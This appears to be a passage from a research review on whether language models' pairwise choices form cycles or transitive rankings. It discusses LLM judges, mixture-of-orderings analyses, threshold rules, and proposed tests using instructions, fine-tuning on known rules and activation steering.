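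For example, suppose a judge prefers model A's answers to the baseline's 70% of the time and model C's answers to the baseline's 60% of the time, so A ranks above C. If the judge prefers C's answers to A's in a direct comparison, a benchmark that used A as its baseline would rank C above A.

The proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every model with every other. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the results into one score per model, and the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. This produced more reliable rankings in the study, but it does not change the judge's preferences. The scores cannot represent a cycle, so checking whether the judge's preferences are cyclic requires the individual comparisons.

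A judge that changes its verdict when two answers swap places may also produce apparent cycles. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures this order effect alongside transitivity to assess how consistent a model's judgments are.

A judge could also follow the rules that produce cycles among delivery plans. It might choose the clearer answer when two answers differ little in accuracy, but the more accurate one when the difference is large. Or it might use different criteria for different pairs, comparing two essays on clarity and then one of them with a third on thoroughness.

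Ordinary answers are poor material for testing these explanations because nobody knows how much they differ in accuracy or clarity. A planned test would need texts with known differences, such as three summaries of the same report with one, two and three factual errors, where the summaries with more errors are easier to read. If the judge ignores a difference of one error but not two, its choices should form a cycle. A control could use summaries with one, three and five errors, so that accuracy decides every choice.

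### Why the results differ

The published figures measure different things:

| Study | Options | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Money gambles | Substantial evidence against either transitivity condition in a set of five gambles | 10 of 300 combinations |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios | A cycle, among triples whose first two choices form a chain | 0% to 14.3%, depending on the model |
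| Wasson and colleagues | Moral wrongs | At least one cycle in a set of seven situations | 24 of 60 sets |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Varied outcomes | A cycle in a randomly drawn triple | Under 1% for the largest models |

The studies also handled the order of the options differently. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders, Buchanan and Foster corrected for them, and Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. A strong position bias can therefore show up in Wasson and colleagues' results but disappear from the other two.

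The options themselves probably account for some of the difference. A model can avoid cycles among gambles or portfolios by combining each option's two numbers with a fixed formula, such as expected value. There is no standard formula for comparing a squirrel's death with an act of disloyalty involving a bake sale. A model may have to decide which features matter for each pair separately, so its basis for comparison can change more easily between pairs.

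How close the options are may matter just as much. Randomly drawn outcomes often differ greatly in value, so most choices between them are easy. Situations that people rate as similarly wrong are harder to separate, and so are answers from two models of similar quality. A test of whether moral choices produce more cycles than money choices would need to correct both for order, score every triple the same way, and use pairs on which the model's preferences are about equally strong.

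Reasoning before answering could also change the results. The models in the gamble, portfolio and moral studies gave their main answers without it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study in which Tak and colleagues tested four conditions for rational choice, including transitivity. They found widespread violations, but fewer in models that used more tokens for reasoning.

Reasoning can strengthen order effects. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking before answering, position bias grew in all four and changed direction in Qwen3 8B. For Llama 3.1 8B, coming first multiplied a portfolio's odds of being chosen by about 1.2 without reasoning and by about 14 with it. The same model also became nearly five times as sensitive to the portfolios' merits, so its answers became firmer as well as more biased. Counterbalancing the order therefore matters for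 reasoning models too, even if they make few errors.

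## Would a predicted cycle show that a model has several internal criteria?

Suppose a model passes the whole test. It takes each step of the predicted cycle on delivery plans X, Y and Z 90% of the time, and it ranks the half-size and double-size plans consistently. It is tempting to conclude that the model has several internal criteria, or even several drives. The argument would go like this:

1. The choices do not come from a single score for each plan.
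2. The model therefore gives reliability and savings a different relative weight in different pairs.
3. It therefore judges the plans by at least two internal criteria.
4. Those criteria are separate drives, which could pull the model in different directions in other situations.

The argument gets weaker with each step. A single score with a 10% error rate cannot produce a cycle in which the model makes each choice 90% of the time. Neither can a mixture of orderings, which can produce a rate of at most two-thirds for every choice in the cycle. If the cycle persists when the order, labels and units change, it follows that the model weights the attributes differently in different choices. Whether this means the model has several criteria depends on what counts as a criterion. Choices between delivery plans cannot provide the evidence needed to conclude that it has drives.

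### One rule or two drives?

A cycle is evidence about how a model combines its criteria, but it is a poor guide to how many criteria the model has. The rule that squares differences in reliability cycles, even though it is a single formula that treats every pair the same way and contains no conflict. If measuring two things counts as having two criteria, then this rule has two, but so does a rule that assigns a fixed dollar value to each point of reliability, which never cycles.

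The threshold rule is just as ambiguous. It could be one policy, "go by savings unless the reliability gap exceeds 4 points". Or, as a shard theorist might describe it, it could be two drives, one for saving money and one for reliability that only large gaps activate. Both descriptions predict the same choice in every pair, so more choices between plans like these would not distinguish between them.

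A strong cycle is evidence against one simple account of several criteria, in which a single criterion, picked at random, decides each choice, because that process cannot exceed the two-thirds limit. A 90% cycle fits a vote among the criteria, or a rule that compares attributes, much better.

### Several criteria without a cycle

A model can also have several criteria and never cycle, because it weighs them in fixed proportions. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe other ways criteria can go undetected. They model a person who judges an automated decision rule by several priorities, each with its own consistent ranking. The usual models, which reduce every choice to a difference between two scores, are a special case of their model in which the priorities never visibly conflict.

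In one of their examples, the chooser can save either 1,000 people or the chooser's own mother from a runaway trolley. In another, the choice is between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Strong priorities conflict in the first case and the chooser is indifferent in the second, but forced choices could split 50/50 in both. Slightly improving one option might distinguish the two cases, because it should tip the choice if the chooser is indifferent but may not if two priorities conflict.

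Some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. For example, someone might not want a rule to harm one group disproportionately. The right choice in one case then depends on what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si prove that separate pairwise choices cannot reveal the most extreme priorities of this kind at all. A test built from triples would miss them too.

### Could the model be imitating people?

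Language models learn from human writing, so a cycle in a model's answers might come from people's choices. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes training a model on such choices directly, by fine-tuning GPT-4o to estimate what percentage of people would choose one lottery over another. A model that always gave the majority's answer would cycle whenever the majority did, as in Condorcet's paradox.

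The two-thirds limit is only a partial safeguard. If everyone in the crowd had a consistent ranking and a model reproduced the crowd's percentages exactly, its choices would be a mixture of those rankings and would stay within the limit. But if the crowd takes each step of a cycle two-thirds of the time, a model that matches it at a temperature of 1 has odds of 2 to 1 of taking each step. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises those odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, which is over the limit. At a temperature of zero, the model follows the cycle every time. Testing at a temperature of 1 avoids this problem, but training can also make a model's answers more extreme, and the temperature setting would not undo that.

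A model that learned from people to ignore small differences still has a threshold if it also ignores them in delivery plans it has never seen. It is harder to tell whether the threshold belongs to the model or to the character it is playing. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 personas with different priorities, then inferred priorities from how the models played three games. The inferred priorities broadly followed the instructions, with exceptions that varied by aim, model and game. A threshold found under a neutral prompt might therefore change when the model plays a cautious accountant.

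### Attributes, criteria and goals

The attributes described to a model may not match its internal criteria. One attribute can affect two criteria, as when a high price makes a hotel seem both less affordable and better. A model may also judge two attributes by a single criterion, such as whether a careful manager would approve the option. And a model that seems to judge by length may be comparing the printed digits, as Sasaki and colleagues found. A cycle on reliability and savings would not show which of these cases applies.

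Choices between outcomes also don't show what a model will work towards. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this with the seven models whose choices closely fitted a ranking. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low.

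Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. An appeal to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models were able to write better. If a consistent ranking did not act as a goal in these tasks, a cycle is weak evidence that a model has two goals.

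### Chawla and colleagues' case for several orderings

Chawla and colleagues make the most developed argument that inconsistent choices come from several orderings inside a model. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four tasks with 50 items each. The tasks were to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

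Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices. They ordered the items by how often each one won, then measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared these shortfalls with those of a simulated chooser, whose probability of picking one item over another depends only on the gap between their average win rates, following the best-fitting rising curve. The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every case. They were also larger when each wording and presentation order was analysed separately, so wording and order biases do not explain the result.

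"Any single noisy ranking" is too broad a description of what this rules out, because Birnbaum's chooser, who has one ranking but makes more errors on one pair than on the others, would also fail the test. Some failures are also tiny. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the typical shortfall was 0.0002 larger than in the simulations, compared with 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model with up to five orderings. The probability of choosing item *i* over item *j* is

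P(*i* over *j*) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

Here πₖ is how often the model uses ordering *k*, and θᵢₖ is the score of item *i* in that ordering. The S-shaped curve σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The term αₖ is the chance that the choice is a coin flip, and it is included because model outputs sometimes describe the choice as random.

They report an *effective number* of orderings, which accounts for unequal use. Two orderings used equally often count as 2, while two used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4.

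| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

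*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra orderings were just fitting noise by predicting choices on pairs they had left out. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. Its advantage was largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

The method can find meaningful groups. Applied to human answers to the moral dilemmas, it found one ordering that protects children and pregnant women, with 59% of the weight, and another that protects doctors and executives, with 26%. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, similar to the first. But the human answers came from many people, so different orderings are expected. When one model produces all the answers, different orderings could have other causes.

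### Orderings that are not values

City populations and half-lives have correct answers, so a model needs only one criterion for each task. Most of the models still needed several orderings for at least one task. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the one it used most. Triples that included Denver broke the strong condition more than twice as often as average. Qwen 2.5 14B had a similar problem with Louisville.

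Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items, and they interpret the orderings in the moral dilemmas as different systems of value. But the mixture model does not distinguish confusion from values. They know the city orderings are errors because they can look up the populations, but the moral dilemmas have no such check.

Conversely, in eight of the 28 combinations, the test rejected a single noisy ranking but the mixture needed only one ordering. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives is the clearest example, with one of the largest shortfalls in the study. Something other than several orderings must explain its inconsistency.

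A cycle could come from a rule that compares attributes. Chawla and colleagues, citing Tversky, list such multidimensional comparison among three known sources of apparent cycles, but they test only a mixture of plain rankings. A threshold rule could easily look like such a mixture. If a chooser follows the cycle on X, Y and Z 90% of the time, the best-fitting mixture has three equally common orderings, even though a single rule produced every choice.

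In simulations with known answers, the method worked well for up to four orderings but less well for five, the maximum the model allows. The highest counts, 4.89 and 4.86, are close to five, which is another reason they are uncertain.

### Why mixtures fitted poorly in the moral-choice study

Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of orderings fitted only 13 of their 60 sets of moral choices. They tested whether any mixture could reproduce a model's probabilities exactly, whereas Chawla and colleagues tested whether several orderings predict choices better than one. The two results are compatible because a mixture could predict a model's choices very well and still fail the exact test.

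The models in the Chawla study could have failed the exact test too. Drawing a ranking at random can reproduce both a coin flip and a noisy comparison of scores, so the study's fitted model can only produce mixtures of rankings. If the underlying choice probabilities broke the triangle inequality, adding more rankings would never make the fit exact. The study does not report how often the probabilities broke it.

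They also fitted the mixture to answers pooled across wordings and orders. Pooling can create much of the agreement, as it did when Wasson and colleagues averaged their sets. Some of Chawla and colleagues' wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes, and others did not. If the model had one ranking as a comedian and a different one without a role, the pooled answers would look like two orderings that the model switches between.

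The other differences between the two studies matter less or are harder to judge. Chawla and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering, while Wasson and colleagues did not. The studies also used different models and moral questions.

There is strong evidence against a single score with simple noise, and reasonable evidence that several orderings often predict better. But there is only weak evidence that a model draws a different set of values from one answer to the next. A good next step would be to fit the mixture separately for each wording and order, and the existing data may be enough for this. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the orderings in models' written reasoning or internal activity, which would be a more independent check.

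### Which interventions already exist?

A model's choices alone cannot show how it makes them, so researchers can change something and see what the model then chooses. They have done parts of four such experiments, but none tests a planned cycle.

| Change | What researchers have done | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Told models which attributes or aims matter | Tell a model to ignore larger differences and see which triples cycle |
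| Attributes | Removed or equalised one attribute in single choices | Do the same within critical triples |
| Training | Trained models on known weighted sums | Train others on a threshold rule and test both blind |
| Internal representations | Steered parts of a judgement and located trained preferences | Edit one attribute and see which choices flip |

### Telling the model to ignore larger differences

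This proposed test uses five delivery plans, *a* to *e*, with reliability rising by 3 points at each step and savings falling. If the model ignores reliability gaps of up to 4 points, its preferences should cycle within *abc*, *bcd* and *cde*. Telling it to ignore gaps of up to 7 points should stop those three cycles and start five others, within *abd*, *acd*, *ace*, *bce* and *bde*.

If the cycles moved this way, it would show that the model can apply a threshold and that the test can detect one. The model might only be following instructions, though, so the result would be little evidence about the cycles it produced on its own. A vaguer instruction, such as "ignore somewhat larger differences than you normally would", would be more informative, because the new cycles would depend on where the model's threshold started.

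If the cycles stayed where they were, the instruction may not have affected the choices, or the cycles may have another cause, such as misread numbers. If they all disappeared, the model might have switched to using a formula to choose.

Instructions do not always change a model's weighting as intended. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes how heavily language models weight 87 attributes when they grade text. Putting the six most important attributes in the prompt raised the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the match between its weights and the target weights fell from 59% to 54%. A researcher should therefore check every pair of plans, since overall results could improve even if a rule has not changed.

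### Removing or equalising an attribute

Freedman and Toni ran the single-choice version of this test by deleting an attribute or setting it to "medium" for both options. GPT-5-mini's earlier choices between drugs suggested that it gave the most weight to efficacy, then safety, durability and adherence. Changing the attributes it weighted more heavily altered more of its choices. In a policy task, equalising effectiveness changed 46% of Qwen3-14B's choices.

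The most useful results come from 314 cases where a model named one attribute as decisive but the formula fitted to its choices indicated a different one.

| Change | Choices that changed: attribute from the formula | Choices that changed: attribute the model named |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set to "medium" for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

This is good evidence that the visible attributes affect the choices, and that the formula identifies the influential ones better than the model's own account does. It is not evidence of separate criteria, because a model that adds everything into one score would also choose differently if an important attribute disappeared.

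Freedman and Toni also checked for something close to a threshold by refitting the formula with separate weights for one-level and two-level differences. The refitted formula predicted 80.45% of new choices, compared with 80.39% before, so most of these models were probably not ignoring one-level differences. But the step from "low" to "medium" may be large, and this check would not detect a threshold smaller than that step. A rule that picks the option that is better on more attributes predicted only 63% of choices, although it cannot choose between options when the count is tied.

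Making the savings equal within a critical triple would also test whether the model gives any weight to a 3-point difference in reliability, though this test is still a proposal. Setting both values equal is better than deleting them, because a model might guess the missing values.

### Training models on known rules

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) built half of this experiment in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five attributes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. The weights inferred from the models' choices between new options correlated with the true weights at 0.84 and 0.87.

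Each character therefore has five attributes and one fixed weighting, so a model that learned the rule perfectly would never cycle. The comparison still needs a model trained on a threshold rule, and suitable training data would be easy to produce. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) already generates simulated choices with a threshold rule, using a random order of importance for the attributes and a threshold of 0.2.

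In the proposed test, two identical copies of one model would learn from the same pairs of options, one learning the threshold rule and the other a weighted sum. A second team, not told which copy was which, would estimate any thresholds, build critical and control triples, and decide which copy had learned the threshold rule. One correct answer could be luck, but the chance of guessing correctly on all of ten pairs of copies would be 1 in 1,024.

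Someone would first have to confirm that each copy learned its rule, because training might turn a sharp threshold into a gradual curve. If the team then succeeded, researchers would know that the method can find a threshold, and how often it wrongly finds one in a weighted sum. If the team failed, a lack of cycles in ordinary models would mean little. Even success would not prove that an ordinary model that cycles uses a threshold, since the squared rule can produce the same cycles. A third copy trained on the squared rule would test whether the team can tell that rule from a threshold.

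The same copies could test the argument for several orderings. If Chawla and colleagues' mixture model found three orderings in a copy trained on one threshold rule, researchers could not treat the number of orderings it finds in other models as the number of criteria those models have.

Asking a model what rule it follows may be simpler, but an accurate answer may not come from observing how it decides. In Plunkett and colleagues' study, the weights that models reported had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they used, and further training on accurate reports raised these to about 0.75. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the models may instead have stored a fact about their preferences during training and recalled it.

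A model can also follow a rule before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's choices correlated with the true weights at 0.82, but with the model's reports at only 0.25. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A model's denial that it has a threshold is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

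### Editing the representation of one attribute

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *activation steering*, researchers add another list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs. In the proposed test, they would look for the direction that represents differences in reliability and use it to make the model treat those differences as smaller or larger.

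Suppose the edit halves the apparent gaps in reliability between X, Y and Z. A chooser with a 4-point threshold already ignores the gaps between neighbouring plans, so only its choice between X and Z should flip. A chooser that values each point at $35 prefers the more reliable plan in all three pairs, and all three choices should flip. If no choices change, the researchers may have found the wrong direction or edited the wrong layer.

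The closest existing work concerns ratings. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separately strengthening and weakening two parts of a judgement about jealousy: how superior the other person seems, and how relevant the comparison is. Changing either part shifted the models' ratings, usually most strongly in the middle and later layers. Steering can also affect choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which a steering vector alone made a model risk-seeking.

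Such edits need their own controls. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a direction associated with an action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, but so did a random direction of the same size. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited the result to the chosen direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that steering may push a model towards an answer's label or position instead of its meaning. Changing how the answers are presented while keeping the edit the same can show which happened. The result varied between models and datasets. For the delivery plans, an edit to reliability should have the same effect whether Z is labelled "1" or "2".

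It makes sense to start with models trained on known rules, because researchers have already located such preferences. Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 pairs of models trained on the same choices, where one model in each pair could describe its preferences accurately and the other could not. In the accurate models, the added training mattered most at layer 38 for both choosing and reporting. In the inaccurate models, it mattered most at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for choosing. Editing layer 38 in an inaccurate model might therefore change what it reports about reliability without changing which plan it picks.

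Even a perfectly selective edit would not prove that a model has separate criteria, because a model that adds up a total must also represent reliability before adding it. Examining what happens after that step would be more informative. If the model reduces each plan to one value, there should be a later stage where raising the value of Z makes Z more attractive against both X and Y. A model that reliably cycles on the three plans cannot be choosing by such values alone.
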